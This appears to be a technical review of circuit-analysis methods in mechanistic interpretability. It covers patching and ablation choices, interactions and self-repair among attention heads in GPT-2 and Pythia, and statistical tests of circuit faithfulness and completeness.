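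The roles depend on the task and the model. On IOI, δ was 0.446 for the attention in layer 9 and −0.122 for the first MLP. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, the first attention layer had the largest swap index on factual recall, but its δ was strongly negative.

The first MLP's jump to first place is weaker evidence for swapping than it appears. That MLP also ranked first when Guo and colleagues computed squared indices for zero and mean ablation. The zero-ablation ranking in their pruning test instead uses the average drop in score, so rises on some prompts cancel falls on others. Much of the difference in rank may therefore come from squaring the effects rather than from the replacement.

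A positive δ is also partly built in. If the component in the earlier example added only c, without the constant 10, swapping would give a mean squared change of 2 and zeroing a change of 1. Guo and colleagues' theory has the same factor. Let C be the mean squared effect of the content that varies between prompts, and N that of the constant part. If the score responds linearly, then

S_swap = C/Var(Y), S_zero = (C + N)/(2 Var(Y)), and δ = (C − N)/(2 Var(Y)).

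Any part without a constant effect thus has a swap index twice its zero index. The observed ratio of swap index to zero index for the first MLP of GPT-2 small was 2.31, only a little higher than two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 5.37, which doubling can't explain.

The linear theory also implies that mean ablation, which leaves the constant part in place, should do no more damage than zero ablation. But on the same pairs, the index was higher with mean ablation than with zero ablation, both for the first MLP (0.103 versus 0.078) and for the attention in layer 9 (0.027 versus 0.009). The sign of δ therefore describes the two experiments accurately, but it is a less reliable guide to what the part contains.

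A pruning test gave mixed results. The model answered 70.0 percent of the factual prompts correctly when it kept only the two parts with the highest swap indices and the other 22 were zeroed at the last token, compared with 57.4 percent when it kept the top two by zero ablation. With four parts, the zero-ablation ranking did slightly better (78.0 against 75.4 percent), and with eight there was almost no difference.

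### A warning flag for indices above one

A true Sobol index is a share of variance and can't exceed one. When the estimate for a part is above one, Guo and colleagues therefore don't interpret that part, because the intervention may have pushed the network outside its usual states. In GPT-2 small this affected 3 of the 72 combinations of part and task, all in the first layer. On one induction prompt, swapping the first MLP's output moved the right answer from first place to 3,408th.

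The flag detects large effects, whether or not the network is in an unnatural state. On factual recall, replacing the first MLP's output with random noise gave an index of only 0.101, although no prompt produces such an output. Conversely, zeroing the component that adds 10 + c gives an index of 101/2 = 50.5, even though that example is entirely linear and no later computation breaks down.

### How the choice of prompts changes the ranking

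In patching, the second prompt supplies the replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising scores and by their denoising scores, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

| Task in GPT-2 small | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular or plural noun | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
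| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (completing a later year) | Last two digits of the year | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names | 0.509 |

On IOI with unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the Greater-Than task it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

The gap between a head's two scores is the interaction between the head and its bypass. In the curvature formula, this interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves each of the two. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. If the curvature stays about the same, moving a head's activation a fraction s of the way should produce s times the full interaction. The measured interaction did grow roughly in proportion to s.

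Whether the two rankings agree depends on how close the prompts are in their activations, not in their wording. The Greater-Than prompts differ by only two digits, yet their correlation is about as low as that for IOI prompts with unrelated names, so a researcher can't tell from the wording alone whether the rankings will agree.

Some of the disagreement comes from heads with effects near zero, because tiny differences can reorder them and a rank correlation counts all 144 heads equally. But important heads also change rank. With unrelated names, one name mover ranks 2nd by denoising and 142nd by noising, while the S-inhibition head that ranks 1st by noising is 133rd by denoising.

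Switching between the mean and individual values from the same corrupted prompts can matter much less. For the first four MLPs on the Greater-Than task, all six pair interactions had the same sign under both replacements. The interaction between MLP0 and MLP2, for example, was −0.391 with the mean and −0.429 with values from individual prompts.

### Interaction and dependence

Two parts can together explain more or less than the sum of what each explains alone, for two reasons. They may interact, meaning that the function combines them, or they may be dependent, meaning that their values are correlated across prompts, so one gives information about the other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) separates these two effects for the inputs of a prediction problem.

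Let v(S) now be the variance of the output that the inputs in S explain by themselves. Let g₁ + g₂ be the best additive prediction of the output from two inputs, and h the part that no additive prediction can capture. Then

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − D, where

D = Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂).

The first term is the contribution of interaction. D is the contribution of dependence, and it is zero if the inputs are independent. The first two parts of D measure how well each input predicts the other's effect.

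König and colleagues illustrate this with an OR gate whose inputs are each 1 half the time but agree in 75 percent of cases. As shares of the output's variance, the terms are:

| Inputs agree | A alone | B alone | Interaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (independent) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 75% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The gate is the same in both rows. Correlation makes each input more informative and reduces the interaction share, because the cases where an additive prediction fails become less common.

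Interaction and dependence can also cancel. One example is y = x₁ + x₂ + √6 x₁x₂, where the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each input explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it, as they do for y = x₁ + x₂ with independent inputs. In the first function, interaction adds 26 percent of the variance and dependence removes the same amount. A complete list of the share of the variance that each group of inputs explains is therefore the same for both functions.

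### Replacing parts jointly or independently

Statisticians disagree about whether replacement values should respect correlations among inputs. One approach draws the missing inputs from their distribution given the remaining inputs, while the other draws them independently. König and colleagues take the first approach because they study relationships in the data, and they consider independent draws unsuitable for that.

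For someone studying the function, respecting correlations can hide a cause. Suppose the score equals the output of component A, and component B always has the same output as A but nothing uses it. If the replacement for A has to be consistent with B, it is the value A already had, so the score doesn't change and A gets no credit. Independent replacement gives A all the credit and B none. But that method goes wrong in the earlier example of two components that always have the same sign, where a large effect comes from giving them opposite signs, which no real prompt does.

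When a researcher removes several parts at once, the result can depend on whether their replacement values come from the same donor prompt. Suppose two parts are each equally likely to be 1 or −1 but always agree on any given prompt, so their product is 1. If both replacements come from the same donor prompt, the product stays at 1. If they come from independently chosen prompts, they disagree half the time and the product averages 0. The difference of 1 between these averages is the generalised covariance that MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose to report. Taking all the replacements from one donor prompt keeps them consistent with each other, but they can still contradict the parts that remain.

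Guo and colleagues bound the resulting error in their swap index. Their ideal index assumes that all parts vary independently, whereas in the experiment the other parts keep the values they had together. The two differ by at most

(16Bε_int + 3ε_dep)/v₀,

where B limits the size of the score and v₀ is a lower limit on its variance. The term ε_int measures how far the actual swap is from the ideal replacement, and ε_dep measures the effect of dependence between parts. Better-matched donors reduce ε_int but not ε_dep.

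In a small artificial network built to rely on correlated activations, the index rose from about 0.01 with close donors to more than 1 with random donors. In GPT-2 small, tested on factual recall, the first MLP's index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether the donor was the most similar prompt or a random one, with no clear trend. Dependence between parts can therefore ruin a swap experiment, but it did not do so for GPT-2 small on this task, and a researcher can check for the problem by varying the donors.

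### How much circuits vary

Even with a fixed type of replacement, a component's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the denoising score's standard deviation across prompts exceeded the magnitude of its mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that for connections between components in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean when they measured effects exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated effects with gradients.

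Despite such variation, an average over 1,000 prompts is reliable because its standard error is only about 3 percent of the standard deviation. Circuit discovery is more fragile because it turns averages into a yes-or-no choice for each connection, and small changes can move connections across the threshold.

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. The average overlap between two circuits, meaning the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means that about 72 percent of their connections are the same. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Newly generated datasets should vary about as much as resampled ones, so sampling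 noise alone probably doesn't explain the lower overlap with resampling.

They also varied the replacement alone, using the instruction-tuned Llama model on the Greater-Than task. Values from corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 16 connections, and mean values gave one of 28. The overlap was 0.571, which equals 16/28, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The two were also about equally faithful, as their answers differed from the full model's on 20 and 19 percent of prompts, respectively. Using a separate mean for each token position gave a circuit of 33 connections, only 14 of which were among the 28, and its answers differed from the full model's on 41 percent of prompts.

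Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most variable near an amplitude of 0.2. They recommend that researchers vary the replacement and report the overlap over at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

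## How strong the interactions are in language models

The choice between these methods matters only if interactions are large. Interactions can be negligible on closely matched prompts. For example, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically on prompts with singular and plural nouns. On other prompts, a head's interaction with the rest of the model can be larger than its own effect.

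### Self-repair

Researchers first found large interactions through self-repair, in which removing a component does less damage than its contribution to the output would suggest, because other components respond to the removal. Wang and colleagues observed this in 2022, when other heads made up for the name-mover heads they had removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla compensated for one another, which they called the Hydra effect. That year, McDougall and colleagues also described copy suppression, in which a head of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and whose opposition weakens when that head is removed. They concluded that the process is noisy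 and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who recount these later findings in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, could however attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked in their own experiments to normalisation.

### The interaction of each IOI head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head of the IOI circuit in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The denoising score is a head's pure effect, and the noising score adds its interaction with the rest of the model. Summed over the heads in each group, the scores are:

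| Group (number of heads) | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 4.48 | −4.28 | 0.20 |
| Backup name movers (8) | 1.07 | −0.62 | 0.45 |
| Negative name movers (2) | −2.46 | 0.39 | −2.08 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | 0.56 | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| Induction heads (4) | 0.03 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Duplicate-token heads (3) | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Previous-token heads (2) | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

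The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0) has a pure effect of 2.58, the largest of the 144 heads. Its interaction of −2.28 cancels most of this, so noising the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. A second name mover, L9H6, has a pure effect of 1.09 and a larger opposing interaction of −1.56. Noising L9H6 therefore raises the logit difference by 0.47, which makes the head look harmful.

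The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. The induction head L5H5, for example, has a pure effect of 0.02 and an interaction of 1.06. Its output helps the model ignore "John", but a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so restoring that output there has almost no effect. These interactions therefore depend on the choice of prompts as well as on the network.

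The interactions between individual heads are also large. The largest of the 36 negative interactions between S-inhibition heads and heads that detect the repetition is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. Ablating either head reduces the other's effect by more than 40 percent. The 36 interactions sum to −3.49, but the eight between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers sum to +2.62. Because such interactions offset each other, the total looks more additive than the parts are. The 26 noising scores sum to 5.66, not far from the 4.75 that the model loses from ablating all 26 heads.

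Of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, three barely depend on the name movers. Their cross-interactions with the three name movers as a group are at most 0.02 in magnitude. These three backup heads still interact negatively with the rest of the model, so a negative interaction with the rest of the model does not show that a head is a backup for any particular group.

Other heads respond when the name movers are ablated. The fourth head that resembles a name mover, L10H6, rises from a noising score of 0.18 to 0.27, and L10H2, which attends equally to both names, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. The largest change is in the negative name mover L10H7, which is outside the backup group. Its score rises from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 after the ablation. This change of 1.52 is larger than the combined change of all eight backup heads, which is 1.06.

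### Conditional co-ablation

Finding such responses by trial and error is slow, because a researcher has to guess which heads to ablate together. Gong and colleagues propose a more direct search, conditional co-ablation, which asks which heads gain importance when a chosen set S is removed. For each remaining head u, they measure how ablating u changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, once in the intact model and once with S already gone. They summarise each change by its size E, the variance of the logit changes when every token counts in proportion to the intact model's probability for it, averaged over prompts. The score is

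score(u) = E(change from ablating u after S is gone) − E(change from ablating u in the intact model).

In an OR gate, ablating B lowers the output by 1 only if A has already been ablated, so B gets a high score. In an AND gate, ablating B lowers the output by 1 only if A is intact, so B's score is negative.

The comparison includes interactions of every order. The effect of ablating u after ablating S is the joint effect of S and u minus the effect of S, so every interaction term without u cancels. Subtracting the effect of ablating u alone leaves the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. With the three name movers as S, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Searching the 141 other heads takes 283 runs per prompt, plus the intact run. But the score compares squared sizes, so it doesn't equal the sum of the interactions, and terms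 of opposite sign can cancel before the squaring.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a head that does nothing. Any score based only on these quantities would then be the same for both.

To test the method, they removed the name movers of GPT-2 small and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, for which guessing gives 0.5:

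| Basis of the ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, with only its correction for cancellation | Intact | 0.665 |
| Correlation with the activity of the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| The same AtP\* score | Name movers removed | 0.779 |
| Change in the AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
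| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The best standard attribution score in the intact model reaches 0.665. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the change in a gradient score does almost as well as the new measure. But the intact model also contains more information about the backups than attribution scores capture, because the backups tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers.

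Despite its AUC of 0.941, conditional co-ablation ranked only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads, and six among its top 20. The choice of labels also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups for their effect after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads without removing anything. These heads attend to the right name and copy it, as name movers do, but contribute little in the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for the correlation with the name movers.

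The controls support the claim that the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues selected 16 sets of three heads from 5,000 random ones, choosing those that best matched the name movers in lost performance, change in output and depth. Removing one of these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40. All the known backups are in layers 9 to 11, but the method still reached an AUC of 0.909 when it ranked only the heads in those layers. Freezing the normalisation scales raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the result.

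Removing the three name movers together lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups together lowered it by 0.30. These group effects are close to the sums of the single effects, which are 0.30 for the name movers and 0.37 for the backups. Removing all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the single effects and 0.72 more than the two group effects combined. The interaction is therefore almost entirely between the groups, and the excess of 0.72 is 28 percent of the intact logit difference of 2.57.

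### Takeover and release

A small loss after an ablation may mean that a spare component has taken over the job, or that another component has stopped counteracting the ablated one. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the score, and a later head B reads A's output and subtracts a third of it. The intact score is 2. Removing A also reduces B's output to zero, so the score drops to 0. The loss is 2 rather than 3 because B no longer subtracts 1, and no component has taken over A's work. The interaction term is 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for an OR gate, even though this network is entirely linear.

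Both processes occur in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution towards the right name before and after they removed the name movers, which had contributed 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the 133 other heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so they compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters.

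Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, changes in all the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the rest.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is release throughout. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons (the core) accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved the core's activation in steps from its value on the given statement, λ = 1, to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, λ = −1. At each step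 they measured the contribution E of other units to the right answer, and found

E(λ) ≈ own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution grows as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

The measured contributions changed steadily with λ, whereas the contribution of a spare part that switches on when the core fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues selected these units for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. On the IOI task in GPT-2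 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is already present in the intact model as opposition. The interaction still exists, though, so anyone using an attribution method has to choose whether to credit A with the 3 it writes or the 2 that the model loses without it.

### Ten heads in every combination

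Conditional co-ablation compares two states of the model, but a head's importance may change across many more. Aghilar and colleagues ran ten heads of the IOI circuit in all 1,024 combinations, with mean ablation, to find the uniqueness, redundancy and synergy of each. For six of the ten heads, the three gains in the logit difference that determine this profile were:

| Head | Role | Smallest | Other nine ablated | Largest |
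|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

L9H9 and L4H11 add 0.53 and 0.44 in their best contexts but have almost no effect when the other nine heads are ablated, so a researcher who scored heads only in that state would probably discard them. Aghilar and colleagues also describe L10H0 as nearly invisible to single patching, but its gain of −0.24 is about as large in magnitude as the 0.22 of an S-inhibition head they tested. A researcher would notice L10H0 and wrongly conclude that it is harmful.

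L9H9 scores −0.05 in the ten-head experiment, although its pure effect in the earlier denoising experiment was 2.58. The score is probably lower because L9H9 has to recompute its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so nothing steers its attention away from "John". Denoising instead copies in the output that L9H9 produced on the clean prompt, when it was already attending to "Mary".

The induction head and the S-inhibition heads complement each other, with an average synergy of 0.383 and an average redundancy of 0.003. The duplicate-token head and the induction head are redundant, with a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226, which fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that both signal the repeated name. Pairs of name movers have sizeable synergy (0.272) and redundancy (0.165), so whether they complement or duplicate each other depends on which other heads are present. All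 these figures come from the most extreme contexts, and typical interactions are smaller.

### Where effects do add up

Researchers study the IOI circuit partly because of its backup heads, so its components may interact more than an average set does. Gong and colleagues report, without giving figures, that random sets of eleven heads, as many as the name movers and backups combined, are approximately additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a median interaction of zero for heads outside the circuit. Ma and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features they studied were also nearly additive.

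The programs compiled with Tracr are even more additive. Of the 129 programs, 99 showed no interaction. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. An interaction can appear only when a later operation uses the patched component together with something else affected by the change of prompt, for example to compare two counts. These results are evidence about the compiler rather than about trained language models.

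Interactions in GPT-2 small seem to be concentrated among heads that work on the same behaviour. They are easy to miss in a random sample of heads, but a circuit consists of heads selected because they work on the same behaviour.

### Larger models

Most of these measurements come from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), but the noising and denoising rankings disagreed even more in the larger GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL.

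Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on eight models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters. No one has labelled the backup heads in these models, so they used sequences of random tokens that occur twice, which a model can continue by induction. They removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten heads that their method ranked highest. Across the eight models, removing these ten heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. But in three of the models, removing the heads ranked highest by single ablation in the intact model did more damage than removing those chosen by their method. The test measures total damage without subtracting what the heads contribute in the intact model, so it shows that the method finds important heads but not how strongly they interact.

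Gupta and colleagues provide a more direct comparison across sizes. They studied six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, on 2,000 new IOI prompts. In each model they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads, or both these and the copy-suppression heads, at their original outputs:

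| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss in logit difference | Loss with backups held | Loss with both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

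The three smaller models restored slightly more than the whole loss, whereas the largest restored about a third, partly because the larger models have less opposition to release. Copy suppression lowers the logit difference by 1.1 in the 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Gupta and colleagues found the same overall trend in OPT, another family of models.

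Components can still interact when there is less repair. Holding the backup heads fixed in the largest model raised the loss by 0.30, although the net change in what all responding heads wrote directly was only 0.07. The main backup response involved 34 heads in the largest model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some responses in larger models may cancel out, but they did not test this.

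Large interactions therefore also occur in models other than GPT-2 small, but their size and net effect differ between models. The largest model in these experiments is Pythia-12B, and the comparison across sizes uses only one task, so it gives little basis for predicting how much self-repair occurs in current frontier models.

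## What a score allows one to say about a circuit

A researcher who says a circuit explains a behaviour may mean that its parts suffice for the behaviour, that the model needs them, that nothing else matters, or that each part contributes a certain amount. If the parts of a network worked independently, measuring the effect of each part on its own would settle all four claims. When parts interact, each claim needs its own experiment, and a circuit can pass one experiment but fail another.

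*ApproxBrain* (2026) distinguishes such claims for a circuit of 148 neurons in a simulated nervous system that controls walking. The circuit is sufficient within a stated tolerance, and no version of it reduced to 146 or 147 neurons is. Each of its three interneurons is necessary. A fourth improves the match, but the circuit works without it. A list of importance scores would rank all four on one scale and hide that difference.

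### Faithfulness is a joint ablation

Denoising shows that an activation is sufficient to restore an output, but this is a weaker kind of sufficiency than a circuit needs. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example of Heimersheim and Nanda, a single neuron is sufficient in this sense. To test a circuit, researchers instead keep all of its parts and ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result with a common formula. In terms of the set function v, with C for the circuit and N for all parts, it is

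Faithfulness(C) = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)].

It equals 1 if the circuit reproduces the full score and 0 if it does no better than a model with every part ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the gap v(N) − v(C) is the patching effect of noising every part outside the circuit at once. It includes the cross-interactions of those parts as well as their single effects. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit form more than 3 × 10³⁵ groups of two or more, each with its own cross-interaction. Single scores measure only the 118 single effects, so a circuit can be unfaithful even if every head it leaves out scores zero. For example, if a circuit leaves out both branches of an OR gate, each branch scores zero, but ablating both lowers the output by 1.

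*FlyHack* (2026) measured how far the effects of single connections can mislead in a model of the fly's visual system. It ablated each of 604 connections separately, ranked them by effect, then kept only the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. Reproducing the model's response on at least six of eight video clips took a median of 320 connections. The ranking used exact effects, so estimation error can't explain why so many connections were needed.

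What a score shows about a circuit also depends on the values that replace the connections outside it. When *FlyHack* replaced those connections with their averages over the same clip, a step-by-step search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained a path from a light receptor to the output. The averages still carried information about the clip, so the supposedly ablated connections were supplying the answer.

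The effects of omissions can also cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit may seem to recover the full score because it leaves out half of the helpful components and all of the harmful ones. Measuring the change in the model's whole output distribution, instead of one logit difference, penalises deviations in both directions. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task.

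Comparing a circuit with random ones is a weaker check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. This shows that not just any set of that size would perform as well. But when a behaviour depends on AND gates, a random set will rarely contain all the inputs to a gate, so it is easy to outperform.

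### Removing the circuit and removing everything

Researchers test whether the model needs the circuit by ablating it and keeping the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this measure completeness. Its ideal value is 0 on the same scale as faithfulness, which means the rest scores as low as if the whole model were missing.

The IOI knockouts of Vaidyanathan and colleagues give both figures:

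| Heads that keep their clean activations | Change in logit difference | Score above full ablation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0 | 3.68 | 100% |
| The 26 in the circuit | −1.44 | 2.24 | 61% |
| The 118 others | −4.75 | −1.07 | −29% |
| None | −3.68 | 0 | 0% |

The circuit's faithfulness is 0.61 and its completeness is −0.29. Ablating the 26 heads did more damage than ablating all 144, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

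No set of single scores for the 26 heads could predict this, because it depends on how the circuit interacts with the other heads. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 before rounding. Counted by what the researcher keeps, it is +2.52, about 68 percent of the total. On the normalised scale,

interaction = 1 − faithfulness − completeness.

If a circuit gets the ideal scores on both tests, 1 and 0, it has no interaction with the rest of the model when each is treated as one part. Requiring both scores therefore assumes that the circuit's effect simply adds to the effect of everything else, which need not be true in a trained network.

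The same four runs show why "the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour" is too vague a claim about contribution. The circuit alone produces 61 percent of the total, removing it lowers the behaviour by 129 percent of the total, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 95 percent. Of these measures, only the Shapley value sums to 100 percent across the circuit and the other heads, whose share is 5 percent. None of the three shows how the circuit's share divides among its 26 heads.

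Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found the same reversal when they ablated connections instead of heads. For both the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit when the replacement values came from a similar prompt, but not when they were zeros. This is probably partly because replacing every connection with its value on another prompt just runs the model on that prompt, so all the values are consistent. Replacing only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, and the remaining parts can then make the correct answer less likely. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

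### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims into hypothesis tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score (between 40 and 60 percent of the time).
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
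- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than most connections on a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two of which came from programs compiled with Tracr:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
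| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The best-known circuits in a real language model fail every test, but these failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit fails the equivalence test if its score is always slightly below the model's, but passes if its score is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. Failing the independence test doesn't show that the remaining part of the model can do the task, because that part's score could be lowest on exactly the prompts where the full model does best. Passing either test means only that the data did not rule out the circuit meeting the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass.

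Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and removing either one did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though they don't meet the ideal.

The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it can't show how many can be removed together. If two connections back each other up, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both breaks the circuit. Shi and colleagues therefore also removed connections cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections without reducing faithfulness, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's. In the IOI circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed connections,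 which they link to components such as the negative name movers.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools for verifying neural networks to guarantee that a circuit works over a continuous range of replacement values, not just for a sample. Its central idea is circuit monotonicity, which roughly means that a sufficient circuit stays sufficient when parts are added. Where this holds, showing that the circuit fails whenever any single part is removed proves that no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient. Any smaller circuit lies within the original minus one part, so if the smaller one worked, that larger one would too. Opposing heads break monotonicity because adding one can make a good circuit worse.

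### AND, OR and ADDER gates in real circuits

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incomplete circuits to OR gates. Besides AND and OR gates, they define a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. A small example contains all three:

C = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄).

The output is 2 when every input is intact. A circuit of A₁, A₂ and A₃ also gives 2, so it is perfectly faithful although one branch of the OR gate is missing. A researcher who wants the smallest faithful circuit would prefer to leave that branch out. Removing the circuit reveals the omission, because A₄ still produces an output of 1.

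The knockout test has the opposite flaw and can pass a set that is not faithful. Removing A₁, A₃ and A₄ reduces the output to 0, so that set passes. But it is not faithful, because it lacks A₂, and A₁ has no effect without A₂. Only the full set of four inputs passes both tests.

Both noising and denoising find all the inputs of an ADDER gate. How many inputs noising finds for an OR gate, or denoising for an AND gate, depends on the search method. If an OR gate has inputs A₃ and A₄, a greedy search that noises connections one by one discards whichever input it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other. Gradient methods miss both inputs because they estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact. Methods that learn which connections to keep also find only one input, and their initialisation determines which.

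Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions, noising and denoising, and compare the results. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The comparison requires the two circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, many ADDER connections appear only there and are mislabeled as AND.

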